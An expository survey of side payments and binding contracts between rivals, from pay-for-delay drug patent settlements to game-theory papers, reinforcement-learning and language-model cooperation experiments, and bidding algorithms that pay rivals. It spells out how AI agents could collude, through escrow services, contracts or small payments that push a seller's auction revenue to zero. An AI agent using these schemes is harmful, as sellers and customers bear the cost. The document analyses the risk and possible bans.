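Turn-taking and favours suit rivals in similar positions. In disputes over American drug patents, one company has a monopoly to protect and the other wants to end it, so they cannot simply take turns. A generic manufacturer may challenge a patent before it expires, and the brand-name company usually sues. In many cases the brand-name company settled by paying its challenger to stay out of the market for some years.

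Suppose a brand-name drug company earns 100 a year from a drug while it has no competition. Once a generic version is on sale, the brand-name company earns 30 a year and the generic company earns 20. The patent has ten years left, and a court is equally likely to uphold it or strike it down at once. Ignoring legal costs and interest, the brand-name company expects 650 from going to court and the generic company expects 100. They could get the same amounts by agreeing that generic sales will begin after five years.

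If the brand-name company can pay the challenger, both can earn more at the expense of patients and insurers. If the challenger waits all ten years, the brand-name company earns 1,000, which is 250 more than the two would earn together in court. Any payment between 100 and 350 leaves both companies better off than going to court. Without a payment, the challenger would reject the ten-year delay because it would receive nothing.

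These payments could take forms other than cash. A brand-name company could hire its challenger to promote the drug, or buy supplies from it on generous terms. It could also promise not to sell its own generic version. The first generic company to challenge a patent can receive 180 days of protection from competition by other generic companies, but not from the brand-name company's own generic version. A promise to hold that version back is a payment in kind because the brand-name company gives up sales that the challenger gains.

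In *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered payments over AndroGel, a testosterone gel made by Solvay. Actavis had agreed to stay out of the market until 2015, more than five years before the patent expired, and to promote AndroGel to doctors. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies described the money as payment for services, but the commission said the real purpose was to delay competition.

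The court ruled that such a payment can violate competition law even if the patent would have kept the generic drug off the market for longer. It declined to presume that these payments are illegal, so courts must judge each one on factors such as its size and any justification for it. Companies can still settle without a payment by agreeing on an earlier date for generic sales.

In the year to September 2012, the Federal Trade Commission counted 140 final settlements, of which 40 (29%) potentially involved payment for delay. Three years later, the total had risen to 170, but only 14 (8%) potentially involved such payment. Because the commission's count included payments in kind, the fall suggests that the ruling stopped many payments and did not merely change their form. The count could have missed favours that left no trace in a settlement, and it does not show how much earlier generic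 drugs reached the market.

Some companies won in court despite such payments. In the first trial after the ruling, over the heartburn drug Nexium, the jury found that the brand-name company had made a large and unjustified payment, but cleared the companies because it was not convinced that a generic version would otherwise have gone on sale sooner.

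## Binding offers to pay for a rival's action

When a brand-name drug company pays a challenger to stay off the market, it is paying a rival for a specific action. Suppose two competing sellers could each make binding offers of this kind before setting their prices. Each could pay the other to keep its price high, so one might expect them to collude every time. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain without cost over well-defined rights should reach the outcome that is best for them as a group.

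Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, final version 2005) showed that two players who can make binding offers to pay for each other's actions often fail to reach the outcome with the highest combined payoff. This happens even when offers are free to make and each player knows the other's payoffs.

### How the offers work

The model adds a stage of offers before an ordinary game:

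1. **Offers:** All players announce at the same time what they will pay each other for each possible combination of actions. The offers are public and binding. A player can promise a reward but cannot threaten to take anything away.
2. **Actions:** The players choose their actions and then pay what they promised.

In the main example, two people decide whether to contribute to a shared project, but the same payoffs could describe two firms deciding whether to undercut each other. Firm 1's payoff is listed first.

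| | Firm 2 holds its price | Firm 2 undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 holds its price | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without offers, both firms undercut and earn nothing. If both held their prices, each would earn 2. A firm that undercuts while the other holds earns 4 and reduces the other's earnings by 3, so each firm should be willing to pay the other 2 for holding its price. If both make that offer and both hold, the payments cancel out. If only one undercuts, it earns 4 but owes the other 2, so it ends up with the same 2 it would have earned by holding.

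However, a firm that expects its rival to make this offer can do better with a different one. Suppose firm 2 offers 2 as planned, but firm 1 promises to pay firm 2 1.10 for each firm that holds its price, including firm 1 itself. The payoffs become:

| | Firm 2 holds its price | Firm 2 undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 holds its price | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

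Firm 1 now does better by undercutting, whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2 can foresee this but still holds its price, because it then earns 0.1 instead of nothing. Firm 1 earns 2.9 instead of 2. It has promised to return most of the reward that firm 2 offered it for holding its price, and the remaining 0.9 is too little to stop it from undercutting.

### What a player can secure alone

Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most it could secure if it were the only one able to make offers. In the example, firm 1 could pay firm 2 slightly more than 1 to hold its price, then undercut that price and earn almost 3. Firm 2 could do the same to firm 1.

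With two players, each can get its solo payoff even when the other also makes offers, because it can cancel any offer by promising to pay the same amount back. A stable outcome must therefore give each player at least its solo payoff. For the two firms, that means at least 3 each, but they can earn at most 4 between them, so they cannot settle on holding their prices. The only equilibria are ones in which they choose their offers at random.

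Small changes in the payoffs can reverse this result. Suppose each firm earned 3 if both held their prices and 1 if both undercut, while a firm that undercut alone earned 4 and left the other with 0. Each firm's solo payoff would still be 3, but the two could now earn 6 together, so binding offers could sustain the collusion.

Offers can also destroy an arrangement that already works. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example with two drivers heading towards each other. The best outcome for the pair is for driver 1 to swerve and driver 2 to go straight, which gives driver 1 a payoff of 1 and driver 2 a payoff of 2. But driver 1 can promise driver 2 a payment of 20 if that happens. Driver 1 will then never swerve, so driver 2 has to. Driver 1 gets 2 without ever making the payment, and driver 2 gets nothing.

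### Competing on price or on quantity

Two sellers together earn the most at the monopoly outcome, which is the worst for their customers. Jackson and Wilkie find that binding offers can sustain this outcome when the sellers compete on price but not when they compete on quantity.

In the price model, which economists call Bertrand competition, the cheaper firm serves the whole market and firms with equal prices share it. Competition drives profits to zero. Suppose a monopolist would earn 100. Each firm promises to pay the other 50 if it undercuts while the other charges the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts slightly earns almost 100 but owes 50, which leaves it no better off than sharing the market. Neither firm can secure more than 50 by changing its offer, so the arrangement is stable.

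This collusion works in a single period, whereas two identical firms without binding offers needed a discount factor of at least 1/2. It also involves no payment, because each firm owes money only if it undercuts, and neither does. An investigator looking for transfers would find none, although the promises might leave a trace.

In the quantity model, or Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 60 minus total output and production costs nothing. Under competition, each firm produces 20 and earns 400. A monopolist would produce 30 and earn 900.

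If only firm 1 could make offers, it could commit to producing 36 units by promising firm 2 a huge sum if firm 1 produced any other amount. Firm 2's best reply would be to produce 12 units and earn 144, so firm 1 could pay it 144 to produce nothing. Firm 1 would then sell its 36 units at a price of 24, earning 864 before the payment and 720 after it. If both firms could make offers, firm 2 could do the same, so each would need at least 720 to be satisfied. That comes to 1,440, far more than the 900 available.

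| | Total output | Price | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Firm 1 alone can make offers | 36 | 24 | 864 |
| Monopoly | 30 | 30 | 900 |

Jackson and Wilkie point out that this failure is good for customers. It does not guarantee them the competitive price, though. If only one firm could make offers, its plan would raise the price from 20 to 24.

### Why a third player helps

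Binding offers work better with three or more firms than with two, even though collusion usually becomes harder as the number of firms grows. Suppose firm 1 promises to pay each of its rivals 100 if firm 1 breaks their agreement. A single rival could cancel that promise at no net cost by promising to pay the 100 back. With two rivals, one of them would have to promise 200 to cancel it but would receive only 100, so firm 1's commitment holds.

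Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, offers can support any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be in some equilibrium of the original game. Three identical firms competing on quantity could therefore sustain the monopoly output. They might also keep competing, because every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when offers are allowed. If two of the three could coordinate their offers, they could cancel the third firm's promises, which would bring back much of the two-player problem.

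The third player could be a non-competitor, such as an escrow service that holds a deposit from each firm and returns it only if the firm produced the agreed amount. In the quantity example, two firms using such a service could each produce 15 and earn 450, compared with 400 under competition. Two AI agents that could not collude through offers alone might therefore collude through an escrow service with no stake in their market.

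### Consent and small steps

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, an offer takes effect without the other player's agreement. *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) examines whether a right to refuse payments would help, using the same payoffs as the two-firm example.

A simple right to refuse payments is not enough to sustain collusion. Suppose the firms have agreed to hold their prices and earn 2 each. The agreement can last only if firm 1 owes firm 2 a payment when it alone undercuts, and firm 2 has committed to accept that payment. Firm 1 can then set the payment at 1.5 and refuse everything firm 2 offers. It undercuts and keeps 2.5 after the payment, while firm 2 holds its price because it earns 0.5 that way and would earn nothing by undercutting too.

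The efficient outcome becomes stable if acceptance can depend on the other player's whole offer. Firm 2 commits to taking firm 1's money only if firm 1 makes exactly the agreed offer. If firm 1 tries to pay less for firm 2's restraint, firm 2 refuses the money and undercuts, and both earn nothing. Firm 1 therefore does better by keeping to the agreement, which earns it 2.

The order of the offers may also matter. Jackson and Wilkie argue that it makes little difference as long as each player can respond to the other's offers. *Alternate contracts for side payments* studies two players who take turns making offers and concludes that this preserves more of a certain type of efficiency than simultaneous offers do.

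Geffner and colleagues propose making offers in small steps. In one of their examples, two players each choose A or B. They get 0 each if both choose A and lose 2 each if their choices differ. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 loses 3. In a single round of offers, player 1 would pay only the 1 needed to stop player 2 from switching back to A. That would leave player 2 with −2, worse than the 0 it gets when both choose A.

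In the step-by-step version, neither player can promise more than 1 per round, and either can end the offers after any round. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises player 2 another 1 if both choose B. Both then choose B, leaving player 1 with 4 and player 2 with 3. If player 1 stopped early, both would choose A and get nothing. The limit on each promise matters because a single large offer could make it impossible to fall back on A.

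For almost any game with finitely many actions, this procedure can support every split of the largest possible total payoff that leaves all players better off than in the original equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that players might still fail to find such an arrangement. The many rounds should be less of an obstacle for software than for people.

Requiring both sides to sign a contract can protect honest traders from manipulation, but it would also make collusion more stable. Jointly signed contracts may therefore pose a greater risk of collusion between two agents than one-sided offers do.

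### Gifts between learning agents

Researchers have tested payments on agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In 2020, Lupu and Precup studied gifting, which lets an agent give part of its reward to another. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that these gifts are only numbers in the training process, not resources the recipient needs for its task. They therefore resemble money more than computing time or data.

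Gifts are voluntary, and an agent that cares only about its own reward has no reason to give once the other has acted. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) points out that gifting therefore cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. Committing to a payment rule before play avoids this problem, and such rules can also influence learning algorithms that bid in auctions.

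Agents could also agree in advance to share their rewards, much as competing firms might own shares in each other. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) looks for the smallest amount of sharing that makes cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each of the two firms in the example gives the other a fraction s of its profit. A firm that undercuts a rival holding its price then gets 4(1 − s) − s = 4 − 5s, compared with 2 for holding. Once s reaches 40%, undercutting is no more profitable than holding.

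### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues let one agent propose a binding contract that transfers reward according to what the agents do. Any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the agents can still act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Under a contract that makes a defector pay the other 1.5, each loses 1.5 when only one defects. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does. Each agent has a reason to sign, because it expects to lose 2 without the contract and 1 with it.

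The experiments covered five environments, each with two, four or eight agents.

| Environment | The problem | What the contract does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | Defectors pay the others |
| Public goods | Each unit invested returns 1.2, shared among all agents | Agents pay for what they do not invest |
| Harvest | Agents eat apples before more can grow nearby | Agents pay for eating an apple that has few others around it |
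| Cleanup | Apples grow only if someone cleans a river | The others pay for each piece of waste removed |
| Emergency Merge | Slow cars hold up an ambulance | The ambulance pays cars that let it pass |

Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracts with three alternatives: gifting, selfish training, and a single controller that chose every agent's actions to maximise the total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts achieved the best possible total reward for every group size, while agents with gifting did no better than a poor selfish equilibrium.

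Standard training with contracts worked less well in the more complicated environments, such as Cleanup with four or eight agents. So the researchers first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, to teach them what each contract was worth, before letting them propose and accept contracts. With this method, agents with contracts did at least as well as the single controller in Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, except in Harvest with two agents. There the agents had so much space that they barely affected each other, and selfish training did best.

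In theory, if the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium gives the group its highest possible total reward. However, the agent that proposes the contract takes the whole gain, leaving the others no better off than if they had refused. The result can fail if two or more agents can propose contracts, because each may try to manipulate the situation in which the others make their proposals. The two players in Jackson and Wilkie's model faced a similar difficulty.

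### Contracts between language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. It tested six models released in 2024 and 2025, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. Every model played with every other, under instructions to maximise its own points.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated fully. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

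| Mechanism | How it works | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The models play once | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, longer record | New partners each round, who also see how earlier partners behaved | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, shorter record | New partners each round, who see only a player's own games | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | The same partners play many rounds | 59% | 99% |
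| Mediation | A mediator can play on the models' behalf | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | The models can agree to pay each other | 80% | 100% |

Contracts raised cooperation the most when all the models were equally common, but repeated interaction raised it nearly as much once users had switched to better-performing models. Blocking contracts might therefore do little to reduce cooperation between capable models that meet the same partners repeatedly.

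To set up a contract, each model proposes a payment for every action. If the number is positive, a player who takes the action receives that amount from the other players, and if it is negative, the player pays that amount to them. The models vote on the proposals, and the winning contract takes effect only if every player signs it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two models earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. A contract could make a defector pay 2:

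| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns more points than defecting whether the partner cooperates or defects, and neither player transfers points if both cooperate. In this game, 81% of the models' own proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the partner did. The average payoff rose from 1.10 without contracts to 1.84 with them.

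Across the four games, the version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered without reasoning first achieved 114% of the possible gain from cooperation under contracts, while GPT-4o achieved 45%. A model can exceed 100% by receiving contract payments or exploiting a partner's mistakes.

Human bidders in the laboratory often shared their gains equally, and it was unclear whether language models would too. In *CoopEval*, the models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and the best reply to other players, and almost never about avoiding unequal outcomes. The instructions encouraged this focus, and written reasoning may not reflect why a model acted as it did. Still, the finding suggests that contracts between models can work without a norm of fairness.

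### The missing customers

One of the four games, the traveller's dilemma, can be read as price competition. Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns 2 more than the lower price and the other earns 2 less. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge 2. Contracts raised the average payoff from 2.19 to 4.13, close to the 5 each would earn if both charged the highest price.

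In a real market, this would be price fixing. But the prompt mentioned only numbers and points, not sellers or prices, and the game has no customers who could lose money. *CoopEval* therefore counts the higher payoffs as successful cooperation, although Tewolde and colleagues name collusion as a risk of their work. The reinforcement-learning experiments also had no outsiders who could be harmed, and they rewarded agents for increasing the group's total.

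These tests show that agents can use binding payments to stop competing with each other when software enforces the contract. They do not show that agents would use such contracts to collude if they knew that customers would bear the cost.

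## Learning algorithms that pay each other in auctions

When bidders in an auction hold back, the seller loses money. The tests of contracts between agents had no outsider who could lose in this way. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies auctions in which bidding software can pay rival software after each sale. It finds that the software's owners usually have a reason to use such payments, and that the seller's revenue can fall to zero. Each agent adjusts its bids to whatever has earned it the most, without exchanging messages or considering fairness.

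The obvious application is online advertising, where advertisers may take part in thousands or millions of auctions an hour and so leave the bidding to software. Kolumbus and colleagues cite evidence from large auction data sets that bidders in these auctions behave much as the model assumes.

### What a no-regret learner does

Regret measures how much better an algorithm would have done by choosing the same action every time. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it for n rounds as

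(1/n) × [maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ)],

where uₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in round t and aₜ is the action the algorithm chose. If a bidder earned 15 over 100 auctions and a constant bid of 0.30 would have earned 20, its regret is 0.05 per auction. A no-regret learner brings this figure down to zero or below in the long run, however its rivals behave.

One common method, multiplicative weights, starts by giving every possible bid the same weight. After each auction it raises each bid's weight according to what that bid would have earned. It then picks the next bid at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If there are 20 possible bids and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hartline's formula gives an upper bound on expected regret of 0.11 per auction after 1,000 auctions and 0.011 after 100,000.

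Multiplicative weights is also a mean-based algorithm, so it almost never chooses an action whose average payoff so far is clearly worse than another's. Money from a rival counts toward that payoff just as auction profit does, so a rival can change the algorithm's behaviour by paying it.

### Payment policies and stability

The model has two phases:

1. **Owners choose payment policies.** Each owner fixes in advance how much its agent will pay every other agent for each possible outcome. The owners know each other's payoffs, and no payment can exceed a large cap, M.
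2. **Agents learn.** The agents play the same game many times. After each round they make the payments their policies require, and each learns from its total payoff.

Owners care about their long-run average payoff. A game is stable if no owner would gain by introducing payments when nobody else uses them. This must hold for every set of no-regret agents, so a game is unstable even if payments are worthwhile only with some learning algorithms.

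### Paying a rival to cooperate

Kolumbus and colleagues begin with an unequal prisoner's dilemma. If both agents defect, each gets 1/3. If only agent 1 defects, it gets 2 and agent 2 gets nothing. If only agent 2 defects, it gets 1 and agent 1 gets nothing. Defecting is better for each agent whatever the other does, so two no-regret learners end up defecting and earn a combined 2/3.

Now suppose agent 1 pays agent 2 0.34 whenever agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 still learns to defect, because the payment does not depend on its own action. When agent 1 defects, agent 2 earns 0.34 by cooperating and 0.33 by defecting, so it learns to cooperate. Agent 1 earns 1.66 after the payment, so both agents earn more than before.

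Owner 2 might likewise try paying agent 1 to cooperate. Owner 1 can prevent this by making agent 1 pay agent 2 the maximum, M, whenever agent 1 cooperates. Owner 2 can return that money, but the cap prevents it from adding a reward, so agent 1 keeps defecting. Jackson and Wilkie's players had no such cap, so each could cancel the other's promise and still add one of its own.

In a second equilibrium, agent 2 defects and pays agent 1 to cooperate. Both agents again earn more than 1/3, but their total is 1 instead of 2.

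### When payments are worthwhile in other games

An owner can profit by paying the other players to move to a new outcome if the move raises all players' total payoff by more than the sum of the other players' claims. A player's claim is the most it could earn when the others play their part in the new outcome, minus what it earns now.

In Jackson and Wilkie's two-firm example, the firms' total payoff is 4 if both hold their prices, 3 if only one undercuts and 0 if both undercut. If firm 1 paid firm 2 to hold and held too, it would have to leave firm 2 with the whole 4, because firm 2 could earn that much by undercutting. If firm 1 instead undercuts and pays firm 2 to hold, the total is only 3, but firm 1 can keep almost all of it, because firm 2 could earn at most 0 without the payment.

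Payments can also help learners that are stuck in a poor equilibrium. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if both choose A, 3 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Agent 1's owner could promise agent 2 a payment of 2 for choosing B when agent 1 chooses A, and also make agent 1 pay agent 2 a large fine whenever agent 1 chooses A. Both agents then learn to choose B, after which neither pays the other. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that a finite game is unstable whenever no-regret learners could settle on an outcome with a lower total payoff than the game's best pure equilibrium.

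In two-player games, neither owner is worse off in equilibrium with payments than without them, because an owner who lost from the payments could cancel them. With three or more players, two of them may make payments that hurt a third.

An owner can also effectively move first by imposing a fine on its own agent. In the earlier quantity example, two competing firms produce 20 units each and earn 400. If firm 1's agent had to pay a large fine for producing anything but 30, firm 2's agent would learn to produce 15. Firm 1 would then earn 450 and firm 2 only 225, and the price would fall from 20 to 15. Firm 2's owner could respond by returning the fine, so this would not be the final outcome. But firm 1's gain shows that a market without payments would not be stable. The example also shows that payments between rivals can lower prices.

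### Second-price auctions

Suppose three bidders value an item at 1, 0.5 and 0.3, and payments have a cap of 10. Ties go to the bidder with the higher value. Owner 1 adopts the following policy, and the other owners pay nothing:

- If agent 1 bids exactly 1, its true value, it pays 0.01 to each rival that bids zero.
- If agent 1 bids anything else, it pays 5 to each rival.

Kolumbus and colleagues prove that such a policy can reduce the seller's revenue to zero for any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ. Here is their proof with the numbers above.

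1. **Agent 1 learns to bid 1.** This bid costs at most 0.02 in payments and never wins at a price above 1. Any other bid costs 10, far more than the item is worth.
2. **The rivals learn to bid zero.** To beat a bid of 1, a rival would have to pay 1 for an item worth 0.5 or less to it. A losing bid above zero earns nothing, while a bid of zero earns 0.01.
3. **The other owners gain nothing by paying.** Owner 2 might want agent 1 to bid low so that agent 2 could win. Agent 1 would need at least 9 to accept a fine of 10 in return for the item. Owner 2 would get back 5 from the fine and an item worth 0.5, so it would lose at least 3.5.
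4. **Owner 1 can hardly do better.** It earns 0.98 of a possible 1, and it can get closer to 1 by making the payments smaller.

With only two bidders, the rival would receive the whole fine and could return it at no net cost. Kolumbus and colleagues therefore use a separate argument for that case. Agent 1 would accept a lower bid only if it still won nearly every auction, so the rival would have little to gain.

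Tiny payments are enough because the rivals will lose anyway and have no reason to prefer one losing bid to another. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), two bidders with values of 1 and 0.5 used multiplicative weights without payments. The weaker bidder's bids ended up spread between 0 and 0.5, and the stronger bidder won almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27, compared with 0.5 if both had bid their true values. A payment of 0.01 gives the weaker bidder a reason to bid zero.

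Members of a bidding ring that holds a knockout auction share their gains, but in this equilibrium the top bidder keeps nearly everything. The theorem proves only that such an equilibrium exists, so there may be others in which rivals get more or the seller earns something.

### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so agent 1 cannot protect itself cheaply by always bidding 1. Suppose instead that it pays 0.25 to agent 2 whenever agent 2 bids zero. The bidders' values are again 1 and 0.5, and agent 1 wins ties.

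The agents cannot settle on both bidding zero, because agent 2 could then win with a bid of 0.01 and earn 0.49, which is more than the payment. Kolumbus and colleagues show that each agent instead varies its bids between 0 and 0.25 in a way that gives the other agent the same expected payoff from every bid it uses.

Let F(x) be the chance that agent 1 bids x or less. Agent 2 earns 0.25 by bidding zero, so every other bid it uses must earn the same:

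F(x) × (0.5 − x) = 0.25, which gives F(x) = 0.25/(0.5 − x).

Let G(x) be the same chance for agent 2. By bidding 0.25, agent 1 always wins and earns 0.75 before any payment. Its other bids must match this:

G(x) × (1 − x) = 0.75, which gives G(x) = 0.75/(1 − x).

Agent 2 bids zero 75% of the time, since G(0) = 0.75. Agent 1 pays Agent 2 an average of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and keeps 0.75 − 0.1875 = 0.5625.

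If the two bids are independent, the higher one is at most x with probability F(x)G(x). The seller's average revenue is then

∫₀^0.25 [1 − F(x)G(x)] dx = 0.25 − 0.375 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.098.

The bidders' payoffs confirm this figure. Agent 2 values the item 0.5 less than agent 1 does and wins 17.9% of the auctions, so the total value created is 1 − 0.179 × 0.5 = 0.910. Subtracting the two agents' payoffs of 0.5625 and 0.25 leaves 0.098 for the seller.

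| | Without payments | Agent 1 pays 0.25 for a zero bid |
|---|---|---|
| High bidder's payoff | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Low bidder's payoff | 0 | 0.25 |
| Seller's revenue | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The low bidder gains four times as much as Agent 1, which introduced the payment. Agent 1 still would not choose another amount, because a payment of p raises its payoff by p(0.5 − p), which is largest when p is 0.25. In general, the best payment for Agent 1 is half the low bidder's value.

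Learning agents' bids are not independent, but Kolumbus and colleagues prove that if the bidding of mean-based agents converges, each agent's payoff and distribution of bids match this calculation. The seller could then earn at most 0.19, however the bids were correlated, because the agents' payoffs add up to 0.81 and the total can't exceed 1.

The researchers also simulated 100,000 auctions between agents using a version of multiplicative weights. With these values and this payment, the bids closely followed the predicted distributions. In further simulations with other values, each agent won about as often as predicted. Other learning algorithms gave similar results. These simulations test the second phase of the model but not the first, because the researchers chose the payment policy themselves.

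The policy gives the seller 0.098, but it may not be an equilibrium, because owner 2 might respond with payments of its own. In any equilibrium between two owners, the high bidder must earn at least 0.5625, since it could return any payments it receives and adopt this policy. This implies only that the seller gets at most 0.4375. Both bidders earn more in every such equilibrium than they would without payments.

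More bidders make this policy less profitable. If a third bidder values the item at 0.3, agent 2 has to bid at least that much to keep the third bidder from winning. Agent 1 then does best by paying 0.10 to agent 2 for bidding exactly 0.3, which raises agent 1's payoff by only 0.014, compared with 0.0625 with two bidders.

### What a ban on payments would recover

The table shows the seller's average revenue with two mean-based learners that value the item at 1 and 0.5.

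| | Competitive benchmark | Learners without payments | Learners with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second-price auction | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |

If a platform blocked all side payments, a seller in a first-price auction would recover all its lost revenue, because mean-based learners that converge without side payments converge to the competitive price. A seller in a second-price auction would recover only about half, because multiplicative-weights learners pay less than the competitive price even without them.

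Suppose the platform blocked only money, and agent 1 paid in computing time that agent 2 valued at 60% of its cost. In the first-price auction, giving agent 2 a value of r would raise agent 1's payoff by

r − (r/0.6) × (0.5 + r).

This peaks at only 0.004, when r is 0.05. The seller's revenue would recover to 0.36. If agent 2 valued the computing time at less than half its cost, agent 1 would not pay. Payments in kind would work better between bidders with similar values. With values of 1 and 0.9, for example, they would be worthwhile unless agent 2 valued them at less than a tenth of their cost.

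In the second-price auction, the payments are so small that losing 40% of their value would hardly matter. A partial ban could therefore have little effect there, but almost end this kind of collusion in the other format.

Owners may also have other ways to collude. Kolumbus and Nisan studied a first-price auction for two advertising slots, one of which attracts half as many clicks as the other. With two equal advertisers, the seller received 31% of the total value when the advertisers told their bidding agents their true values, but only 11% when they strategically misstated them, even though neither advertiser paid the other.

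### How other algorithms behave

The first-price result depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose two bidders both value an item at 1 and match each other's bids in every round, cycling through 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. If they split ties equally, each earns about 0.27 on average. Any fixed bid would earn less against the same sequence, so neither bidder has any regret, yet the average price is 0.46 instead of 1. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that one can design no-regret algorithms that follow such a schedule, but mean-based algorithms cannot settle on it.

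*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) describes an experiment in which two Q-learning bidders that both valued the item at 1 took part in a million auctions. The experiment was repeated 1,000 times. The average bid fell to 0.24 in first-price auctions but stayed competitive in second-price auctions. The difference arises because the winner of a first-price auction gains by lowering its bid until it is just above its rival's, which helps the two return to low bids after one of them experiments with a higher one.

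Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions competitive again. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its Ad Manager display auctions to first-price. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports that the lower revenue in first-price auctions appears only when identical bidders use specific forms of Q-learning.

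A regulator might therefore consider requiring algorithms that do not collude by themselves. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) identifies a broad class of them. A domination-avoiding agent learns to almost never use an action that has nearly always earned less than some other action. All mean-based learners belong to this class, but some no-regret learners do not. Nisan and Zerah prove that in a standard model of price competition, two such agents end up close to the competitive price. Q-learners can avoid this outcome because they consider future profits and may give up a sale today to prevent a price war.

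This requirement would not stop agents from colluding through payments, because payments change which actions earn less. In the prisoner's dilemma above, agent 1's payment makes defecting the worse choice for agent 2, so two domination-avoiding agents would learn the outcome that agent 1 paid for. Kolumbus and colleagues likewise argue that existing tests of whether an algorithm resists collusion or manipulation do not cover payments.

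### What an owner needs to know

The model assumes that owners know each other's values, but the policies do not require them to know these values precisely. In the second-price auction, owner 1 needs to know only that it has the highest value and roughly how far ahead it is. In the first-price example, any payment below 0.5 leaves owner 1 better off. Paying 0.10 or 0.40 instead of the ideal 0.25 still raises its payoff by 0.04.

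An owner might also use payments to discover a rival's values. Raising its offer until the rival switched actions would not be enough, because a learner's choices also depend on its past earnings. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that works with any no-regret learner. The payer keeps adjusting its payments to minimize the learner's total reward, while the learner tries to maximize it. On average, the payments come to offset the differences between the learner's actions, which reveals what each action is worth to it.

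The number of rounds this takes grows only polynomially with the number of possible outcomes. Once the payer knows the game, it can steer the learners towards the outcome it wants. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) develops a similar approach for games where players have private information, and proves that the average payment per round shrinks to zero.

In Zhang and colleagues' method, however, the payer does not play the game and can send signals to the agents. A bidder would have to learn its rivals' values while competing with them, and those rivals might be trying to learn its values too.

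### Commitment, learning costs and enforcement

Agent 2 learns from the payments it actually receives, so it does not have to trust agent 1's promises. But something must hold agent 1 to its policy, including the fine for bidding anything but its true value. In the second-price example, trying any other bid costs agent 1 ten times what the item is worth. These costs do not affect the theorem, because their average approaches zero as the number of auctions grows without limit, but they could matter in a short series. Owner 1 could avoid them by instructing its agent to bid 1 every time, although the agent would then no longer be learning.

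Owners also choose their policies only once. Kolumbus and colleagues do not examine what happens if owners keep revising them, or if the seller responds to falling prices by setting a reserve price.

The model also includes no penalty for making payments. In the first-price example, an expected fine of more than 0.0625 per auction would deter owner 1. In the second-price auction, the fine would have to be about 0.27, because payments raise the high bidder's profit from 0.73 to almost 1. Kolumbus and colleagues note that competition law restricts payments between firms, but they worry that agents with their own funds would pay each other whenever it improved their results.

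### Simpler promises that agents can learn

A payment policy has to specify an amount for every possible outcome, and ten agents with ten possible bids each can produce ten billion outcomes. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, propose a simpler arrangement in which each agent promises every other agent a single payment for keeping to an agreed strategy. Ten agents would need only 90 promises.

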